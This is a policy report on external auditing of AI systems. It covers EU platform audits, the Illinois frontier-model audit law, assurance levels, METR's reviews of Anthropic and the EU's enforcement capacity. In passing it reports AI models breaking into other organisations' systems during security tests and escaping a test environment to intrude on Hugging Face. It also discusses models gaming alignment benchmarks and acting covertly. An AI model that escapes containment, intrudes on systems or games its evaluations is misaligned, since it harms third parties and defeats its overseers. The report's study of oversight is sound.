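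### What the published audits can tell readers

The large platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four of these reports, including EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. The duties it looked at include offering users recommendations that don't depend on profiling. It argues for strengthening compliance checks with algorithmic auditing, which directly tests how the recommendation software behaves.

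An auditor can confirm that a platform has a switch for turning off profiling by reading the design documents and opening the settings. To find out whether the switch works, someone has to create test accounts with different interests, turn profiling off and see whether their recommendations still differ. Before the first audits, *Auditing Recommender Systems* proposed a related approach that starts from specific risk scenarios. For example, an auditor might ask what the app shows a 14-year-old who has watched three videos about dieting.

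Critics also object that auditors had no agreed benchmarks and relied on the platforms' own definitions. The DSA requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline. If one platform defines this as 24 hours and another as seven days, and both meet their own target 98% of the time, both could get a positive conclusion, even though the second might take a week to remove a threat. This reliance comes partly from the Commission's rules, which require platforms to tell auditors which benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance.

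The auditors have a reasonable defence. Their professional standards require them to judge a company against suitable criteria, but only the courts, not an accounting firm, have the authority to decide what a vague word in an EU law means. If the auditor prints the platform's definition in the report, the Commission and the public can at least object to it. But this defence works only if the auditor also judges whether the definition is reasonable, because otherwise the platform in effect sets the standard it is audited against.

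The Commission sees later guidance as the main solution. The DSA requires it to promote voluntary standards for these audits, and in July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting children online, which it uses as a benchmark when enforcing platforms' duty to do so. Auditors can now check a platform's settings for children against these guidelines. The Commission could publish similar guidelines on response times without a new law. Until it does, audit opinions on different platforms will often be hard to compare because they use different definitions.

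It's also unclear how much the audits have contributed to enforcement. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, in December 2025. It had opened the investigation into X in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit.

### AI built into very large platforms

These audits now also matter under the AI Act, because the AI Office supervises AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe the platform's DSA risk assessment, its measures against those risks, and its audit as the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion when they analyse these documents. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

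If a professional network with 50 million users in the EU adds software that ranks job applicants, the provider assesses that software itself under the AI Act. The DSA audit may therefore be the software's only regular examination by an outsider, an advantage it would lack if sold separately.

The DSA auditor checks whether the network has met its duties under the DSA. The auditor might confirm that the network considered the risk of discrimination and took measures against it, without calculating how often the software selects men and women. An impact ratio has faults, but it would give the Commission something more specific to question. The Commission could ask for such figures in its own investigation, but it would need a reason to start one, and a positive audit opinion could make an investigation less likely.

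The preamble also allows authorities to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Officials who learned of a biased ranking tool from the confidential part of a DSA audit might therefore need the platform's consent to use that evidence in an AI Act case. Presumably they could still read the published version and request the evidence again under the AI Act.

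## Auditing the developers of frontier models

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which no other US state does. The auditor will mainly check whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself, whereas New York City's auditors calculate a ratio that the city has defined. Until the Illinois audits begin, the best evidence of what outsiders can find inside an AI company comes from voluntary reviews, particularly those of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

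### One audit under the Illinois law

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a developer that sells a frontier model worldwide and has, for example, annual revenue of $2 billion must publish a frontier AI framework on 1 January 2028. Its duty to hire an auditor begins the same day, but the Act sets no date for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, suggests that developers consider a trial audit beforehand, to find and correct problems while there is no penalty for them.

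The law the governor signed has the same audit provisions as the engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website, which is the version the Senate sent to the House.

The developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. No state agency approves auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

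Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, apart from a fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest or set a minimum, so it's unclear whether a firm would be disqualified because its pension fund holds a few of the developer's shares. The Act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client or expressly stop the auditor from selling that client other services. The EU's Digital Services Act restricts both.

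The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to compare a test result with a release decision read days later. The Act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary, or whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wants to repeat a safety test may have to negotiate for permission.

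The auditor then writes a report that must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility and the power to act on it
- who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
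- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed

"Substantially complied" leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run 12 safety tests before each release, and it releases five models in a year. If it skips two of the 60 tests, it has done 97% of what it promised. But that percentage is a poor guide to compliance if both skipped tests checked whether its most capable model could help build a biological weapon.

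The audit also covers only Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor wouldn't necessarily check whether the developer had reported every incident to the state. The auditor would still have to look at the developer's procedures for responding to incidents, because the framework must describe them.

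### Redaction, publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

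The agency and the Attorney General can request access to the report, but the Act allows the developer to make the same redactions for them as for the public. Another provision exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps when a developer hands one over voluntarily or during a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so the evidence should still exist if a dispute arises.

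Skipping the audit counts as a violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York. For the developer with annual revenue of $2 billion, the $1 million maximum for a first violation is less than five hours' revenue, and bad publicity would probably cost it more.

The Illinois Act doesn't oblige the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, whereas a platform that receives a negative audit under the Digital Services Act must at least explain in writing how it will respond. In Illinois, the pressure to adopt them comes from the risk that the Attorney General will use the auditor's findings as evidence. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the process. This advice is sensible for a company, but it could make audits less useful,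 because engineers who expect a lawyer to read every memo may write fewer of them and leave the auditor with less to examine.

A developer may eventually be able to comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois one, but the state can accept a federal law only if it requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a government review of new frontier models. That review wouldn't meet the Illinois condition because it is voluntary.

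### Outside assessment in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. Each developer decides how much outside assessment to promise in this description, which Latham & Watkins calls "a self-described policy commitment". The developer must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model.

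*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before legislating further. Companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and gives public bodies some power to verify what they claim. The report concedes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". At present, the state's arrangements for checking companies' claims are considerably less developed than those that rely on companies to manage their own risks.

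The EU's Code of Practice requires more outside work than either state, but of a different kind. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. The company must give them enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, because it could use them to train the model to pass.

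A company can do without external evaluators in two cases:

- The model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. A smaller version of an existing model that knows less about dangerous viruses might qualify for the biological risk.
- The company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

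The second exception is realistic but slightly odd, because a shortage of evaluators makes it easier to release a model that no outsider has tested. The Code doesn't specify how much more cautious a company that uses the exception must be. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer that can't find an auditor breaks the law.

The Code's evaluators and the Illinois auditors would notice different failures. An evaluator could discover that a new model helps people attack power stations, but might never learn that managers ignored the company's own release procedure. An Illinois auditor should notice that, though possibly months after the release. A yearly audit is slow for an industry in which a company may replace its best model several times between reports.

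### Can a weak framework pass?

The main objection to the Illinois audit is that it measures a company against its own promises. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and to run 40 specified tests first. Its competitor promises only to "consider appropriate measures" if it identifies serious concerns. The first developer runs 38 of the tests, and its audit report lists two deviations. The second keeps its promise by holding a meeting to consider measures, and gets a clean report. A reader who saw only the results would wrongly trust the second developer more, because the results don't show how little it promised.

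A dispute over Anthropic's safety policies suggests that this problem arises in practice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws. Calvin objected that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", and that the weaker document had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. An Illinois auditor would presumably check the document that Anthropic published to comply with the law, even if its voluntary policy was stricter.

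Supporters of the audit can reply that publishing the frameworks lets outsiders see which are weak. Calvin could criticise Anthropic's compliance framework because the company had published it. Companies must also publish any material change, which makes it hard to remove a promise quietly before an audit. Without an audit, a strict framework might be worth no more than a weak one, because nobody outside the company could tell whether its staff followed it. Once an auditor has confirmed that two companies do what they promise, customers, insurers and legislators can compare the promises.

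The reply is convincing where frameworks are specific enough to compare, such as when one company commits to 40 tests and another to ten. It is much less convincing where they are vague, because an outsider can't compare "appropriate measures" at one company with "proportionate safeguards" at another. Visibility also helps only if somebody acts on it. As in California, developers can set an undemanding threshold without violating the law, and auditors' recommendations under the Act concern compliance, not how much risk is acceptable. The Act does not prevent auditors from listing every commitment that was too vague to test, which would make the problem easier to see.

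In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) supports a role for outside evaluators but raises a more basic worry, that plans for "verifying" and "auditing" go beyond what the science can yet support. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may simply have learned in training to do well on such tests. On this view, an auditor can verify that a company ran the benchmark, but the result may be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

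The limits of the science of testing models are a reason not to read too much into a clean audit. They are a weaker reason to postpone audits, because auditors can establish some important facts without advanced science, such as whether a company ran its tests before or after release and whether it reported all the results or only the good ones.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of a clean audit report depends on what the auditor was able to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and would probably gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful because they specify what an auditor has to take on trust.

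| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | What the audit can find | Readiness as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Possible already |
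| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; deeper access to important systems, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, policies that staff ignore | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, and the power to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
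| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the chips | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss a determined fraud. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. These checks would expose a company that published only its best results, but might not expose one that kept a second, more dangerous model on servers unknown to the auditor.

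The framework is also meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. They describe four kinds:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while a riskier model with wider permissions runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
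- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a single chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the model are not, and a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

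The main obstacle to the upper two levels is accounting for the company's computing power, not money. An auditor has to do this to rule out a secret training run. Suppose the company's chips can perform 10^27 operations in a year, and the auditor can account for 88% of them from its records. The remaining 12% is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model above the threshold in the state laws. The auditor would therefore need to account for more than 90% of the operations, using records that the company can't have altered.

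Reliable methods for producing such records don't exist yet at the necessary scale. AAL-3 would use cryptographic logs that link each model to the computation that produced it. AAL-4 would add checks built into the chips, and inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. A related technique lets outsiders test a model in a sealed computing environment without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that no customer used.

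The Illinois law doesn't specify an assurance level. Its audit resembles AAL-2 in some respects, since it covers the company's internal controls and its internal use of models. But one auditor might confirm that a manager signed the release form, while another might rerun the tests behind it. Both could probably call their work an audit, and readers would see the difference only in the section on methods. Stating the assurance level on the first page would help readers who don't reach that section.

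### What METR found at Anthropic

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR examined whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion. That is a harder question than the one an Illinois auditor has to answer, which is whether a company followed its own procedure.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

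Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued at length that catastrophe from misalignment was unlikely. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic based the argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knew about.

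In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

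The reason the risk is low determines how long the conclusion holds. Good safeguards might still work on the next model, but limited capabilities no longer offer protection once the next model is more capable. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had written the report it promised without considering why the risk was low.

METR's October review was fairly limited. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review of the draft. Still, readers have to take some reassurance from METR's decision to publish criticism, since they would not have known about a vetoed review.

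*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports Anthropic's 15 October announcement that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and workspace. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

### The November assessment and its redactions

METR published the first results of this deeper access on 5 November. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

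In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought the August report understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so anyone comparing the two reports had to account for the change.

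Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether important findings depended on it. In the assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't check METR's estimate without that evidence. They know only that it is missing and that it matters. The Illinois law gives auditors no comparable right to disclose redactions, because the developer redacts the report and explains the redactions itself. An auditor there would benefit from putting such a right in the contract.

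On 10 November, in an amendment to its S-1 securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its policy allows either basis, so Anthropic was not conceding that METR was right about the July models. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have played a part, though Anthropic could have reached the same decision without it.

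Outside review can also help before it begins, because the developer has to prepare its records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. METR didn't discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have overlooked it for longer if it hadn't been preparing material for an outsider.

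### How independent METR is

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to check Anthropic effectively, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

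METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence against the suspicion that friendship determines its findings, but they don't resolve the concern about its authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors when he proposed them, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. An Illinois auditor would have a legal right to the necessary materials, though the developer could still replace the auditor the following year. On personal ties, the Illinois law is hardly stricter than METR's own practice. It prohibits financial interests but otherwise only requires the auditor to disclose conflicts, so a lead auditor could apparently live with the developer's head of safety if the report disclosed it.

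### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications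 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who improperly shares secrets, even with a safety evaluator. But colleagues who don't know what they are allowed to share may tell the next evaluator as little as possible, whatever the company intended.

The Illinois law forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the Act to the state's agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The independent auditor isn't on that list, so an engineer who told the auditor about a skipped test might have to rely on other laws for protection.

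## Whether the institutions have the staff, money and time

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name notifying authorities, which appoint assessors (called notified bodies), and market surveillance authorities, which check systems after sale. Most missed the deadline. In the summer of 2026, Ireland had a notifying authority to which a company could apply to become a notified body, but Austria had not yet named one.

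### How many authorities there are

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the AI Act, counted nine member states that had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including Germany and France, had named one authority or published plans, and six had named none.

Official lists give different figures because they count single points of contact, the offices that each country must name to the Commission as its contact for other authorities. Euronews (2025) reported seven in September 2025, and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a count of eight from a European Parliament briefing in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also listed eight that spring, three of them awaiting a final national decision. The list has probably grown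 since, because Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* refers to published contacts in all 27 member states.

Even the status of a single country can be unclear. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark as finished because a law naming its authorities took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor. The two sources may be referring to different parts of the Act.

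At the other extreme, CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts every existing product regulator that might encounter AI, including the Greek recycling agency. The law firm mainly worries that so many authorities will interpret the Act differently. The count is also a poor measure of capacity, since a recycling agency probably has nobody who can examine a face recognition system.

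### How many notified bodies there are

*Article 35* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the bodies designated under the Act. It publishes such lists for medical devices in a database called NANDO. Companies that sell compliance services disagree about how many bodies have been designated under the AI Act, so a provider should rely only on the Commission's list.

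The number is unlikely to be large. An assessor has to apply in the country where it is established, and in June 2026 most countries did not yet have all their authorities in place. The Dutch Accreditation Council, for example, accredited DEKRA in March, before the Netherlands had an authority that could use the accreditation. The country published a draft law naming its notifying authorities only in April.

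### The AI Office and its counterparts

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before these powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI safety unit had about 40 people. Both figures describe one unit; the whole Office had more than 100 employees in 2025.

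METR assigned six people to Anthropic. If the AI Office assigned six officials to each developer, 36 officials could cover six companies. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030.

The Digital Omnibus gives the Office more work, including supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts. The Commission could fill 15 of these by moving existing staff, which left 38 to find. The preamble to the final law calls for "adequate" resources and enough permanent technical experts, but gives no number and leaves funding to the normal budget negotiations.

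More staff would not remove legal doubts about when the EU can act. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk relays that it was unclear whether the EU could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

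In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in yearly funding, but it cannot force a developer to hand over a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also tests models by voluntary agreement. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 fiscal year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so that budget would pay for ten at most.

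### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A provider of face recognition would have needed either complete standards or a notified body. The standards were unfinished, and many countries had no authority in place to appoint notified bodies. A provider that did everything it could to comply might therefore still have had no lawful way to put a new system on the market.

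The standards bodies had already missed their original deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament records that they also missed an extended deadline in August 2025, though the extended deadline is a year later in the Council's timetable. The legislators concluded in the preamble to the Omnibus that these delays would raise costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

The Commission had proposed that the rules apply some months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and made the two deadlines the fixed start dates. Fixed dates let companies plan and give slow governments more reason to hurry, but the rules will now apply even if the standards are still missing. The public will also wait 16 months longer than under the original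 timetable for the Annex III protections, and a year longer for those covering products.

Standards for general-purpose models could take even longer. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested them. The first standard for high-risk systems was published that month, 41 months after the Commission's request. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a first standard in June 2030.

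### Team-NB's warning

Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, doubts that the extra year will be enough for AI in medical devices. It says almost two years had already passed with little progress on national procedures for designating AI assessors. It says designation may not begin until early 2027, after the EU and the member states have adopted the necessary rules. That would leave about 19 months to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Team-NB expects bottlenecks near the deadline and, if policies don't change, "a failed implementation" for medical devices. It adds that late standards will complicate each assessment.

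Team-NB's members sell these assessments and would benefit from a simpler designation procedure, particularly if it spared them a second full application. But they also have direct experience of how long designation takes.

The list of codes and the temporary power for existing product assessors in the final Omnibus may ease the problem somewhat by shortening the wait, but authorities must still check each body's competence first.

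### What happened with medical devices

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation is the closest precedent. It required every notified body to apply for a new designation, including the more than 50 that had worked under the old rules.

| Date | Bodies designated under the new regulation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 0 | Bodies could start applying |
| January 2019 | 1 | First designation |
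| May 2021 | 20 | The regulation began to apply, a year late because of the pandemic |
| January 2023 | 36 | The Commission proposed a longer transition |
| 2025 | About 50 | The number was close to its old level |

The first designation under the medical device rules took 14 months. If AI Act designation began in January 2027 and took as long, the first body would be ready in March 2028, five months before the rules for products apply. Many applicants already hold other designations, which should make the process faster, but so did many of the medical device bodies.

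A backlog had formed by the time the number of bodies recovered. In its January 2023 proposal for a longer transition, the Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and that the bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Certification commonly took 13 to 18 months. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024, but the bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then.

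Legislators responded in March 2023 by extending manufacturers' old certificates to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024. Meanwhile, authorities designated more bodies and let them do some audits remotely and reuse evidence from earlier assessments.

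These measures overlapped, so it's hard to tell how much each one shortened the queue. The extension kept devices on sale, as intended, but did not increase the number of trained assessors. Its most useful feature was probably the condition that manufacturers join the queue early. The Omnibus sets no such condition, so a provider of medical AI can still wait until 2028 to look for an assessor.

The timing makes this worse, because the AI rules for products start to apply in August 2028, between the two extended deadlines for medical devices. The same bodies, and often the same people, will still be working through the backlog of medical devices when requests for AI assessments start to arrive.

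### An illustrative queue

A simple calculation shows how a shortage of assessors turns into a delay. All the figures are invented. Suppose 500 AI systems need an outside assessment that takes 60 assessor-days each:

500 × 60 = 30,000 days of work

Eighty assessors who each spend 150 days a year on these assessments supply:

80 × 150 = 12,000 days a year

Assessing all 500 systems therefore takes 30,000 / 12,000 = 2.5 years. If the assessors could not start until February 2028, they would finish about 100 systems by August.

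Doubling the number of systems, doubling the days per system or halving the number of assessors would each double the wait. Which matters most depends on how uncertain each one is. The figure of 150 working days can't be far wrong, because an assessor also needs training and holidays. The number of systems could easily be wrong by a factor of three, as appliedAI's wide range for the share of high-risk systems suggests. Clearing the queue would take a year and a half with 300 systems and four and a half years with 900.

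The calculation also assumes that no new systems join the queue, and this turns out to matter even more:

| New systems a year | Days a year left for the original 500 | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 2.5 years |
| 50 | 9,000 | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 6,000 | 5 years |
| 150 | 3,000 | 10 years |
| 200 | 0 | Never |

Updates could produce many of these new cases, because a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If providers substantially modified each of the 500 systems every two and a half years, that would add 200 assessments a year, though a repeat assessment might take less than 60 days.

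The EU has shortened the initial queue for assessment by exempting designs that are lawfully on the market when the rules start to apply and remain unchanged, even if the provider has sold only one unit. The exemption helps more with a lift component that stays the same for ten years than with software that its developer rebuilds every year.

### Ways to shorten the queue

Suppose 100 new systems arrive each year, so that clearing the queue takes five years. Hiring 20 more assessors would reduce this to 3.3 years. Cutting the average assessment from 60 days to 45 would reduce it to three years without hiring anyone. Authorities will therefore be tempted to shorten assessments, and how well the shorter assessments identify risks will depend largely on what the assessors leave out.

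**Reusing existing certificates** saves time when an earlier assessor has already answered the same question. The Omnibus confirms, for example, that an AI system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its Cyber Resilience Act declaration covers them. But an assessor may wrongly accept a certificate that covers an older version or a different question. A declaration about passwords and software updates is no evidence that a face recognition system can resist someone wearing glasses designed to fool it.

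Pooling experts would help small countries that can't employ a specialist in every technology. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel whose experts member states can consult, and under the Omnibus, a state should pay them no more than the Commission would. An expert who visits for two days will understand a system less well than an assessor who has studied it for two months. If all countries consult the same few experts, they may all miss the same fault.

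**Shared testing facilities** would spare each notified body the cost of building its own laboratory. For face recognition, one facility could collect photographs of 10,000 volunteers, with their consent, and test every provider's system on them. The results would be easier to compare than those from ten laboratories using different photographs. But providers would gradually learn how to score well on the test, so the facility would have to keep the photographs secret and regularly replace some of them.

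Fees can pay for more staff, though not immediately, because experienced assessors are scarce and AI companies can usually offer them more. A fee for each assessment makes the assessor depend on its clients, so a yearly levy that is due whatever the result better protects its independence. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission already charges very large platforms a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, which is at most €5 million for a company with a net income of €10 billion. A similar levy on large model developers could pay for a good part of the staff that the AI Office lacks. Assessments would lose little rigour as long as the companies had no influence over how the Office spent the money.

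Automated testing could save the most time on repetitive work. Software can run a million face comparisons overnight or check whether a provider's documentation contains every required test. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* reports that notified bodies are among the organisations already using AI in healthcare regulation. But automation is better at finding faults that are easy to measure, and if the provider and the assessor use the same language model to review a risk assessment, both may overlook the same omission. An assessor could reasonably let software repeat the provider's measurements and spend the days saved interviewing engineers and asking why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable.

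## Proposals to replace the present arrangements

Under present laws, the developer usually chooses the assessment method, hires any assessor, and decides whether to release the system. Most reformers want to give at least one of these decisions to someone else. Others think the EU already asks too much and want to remove some of companies' legal duties.

| Design | Who sets the method | Who assesses | Who pays | What happens on failure | Problem it is meant to solve |
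|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | The agency | The agency, largely from the company's own test data | The company, through fees, and taxpayers | The company may not release the system | Developers decide how much risk is acceptable |
| Public testing body | The body | Its own staff | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | Anything from a bad published result to a ban | Assessors depend on their clients |
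| Regulatory market | Private regulators, within targets set by the government | The private regulator | The company | The company must fix the fault; a lax regulator loses its licence | Government rules change slowly and experts avoid government jobs |
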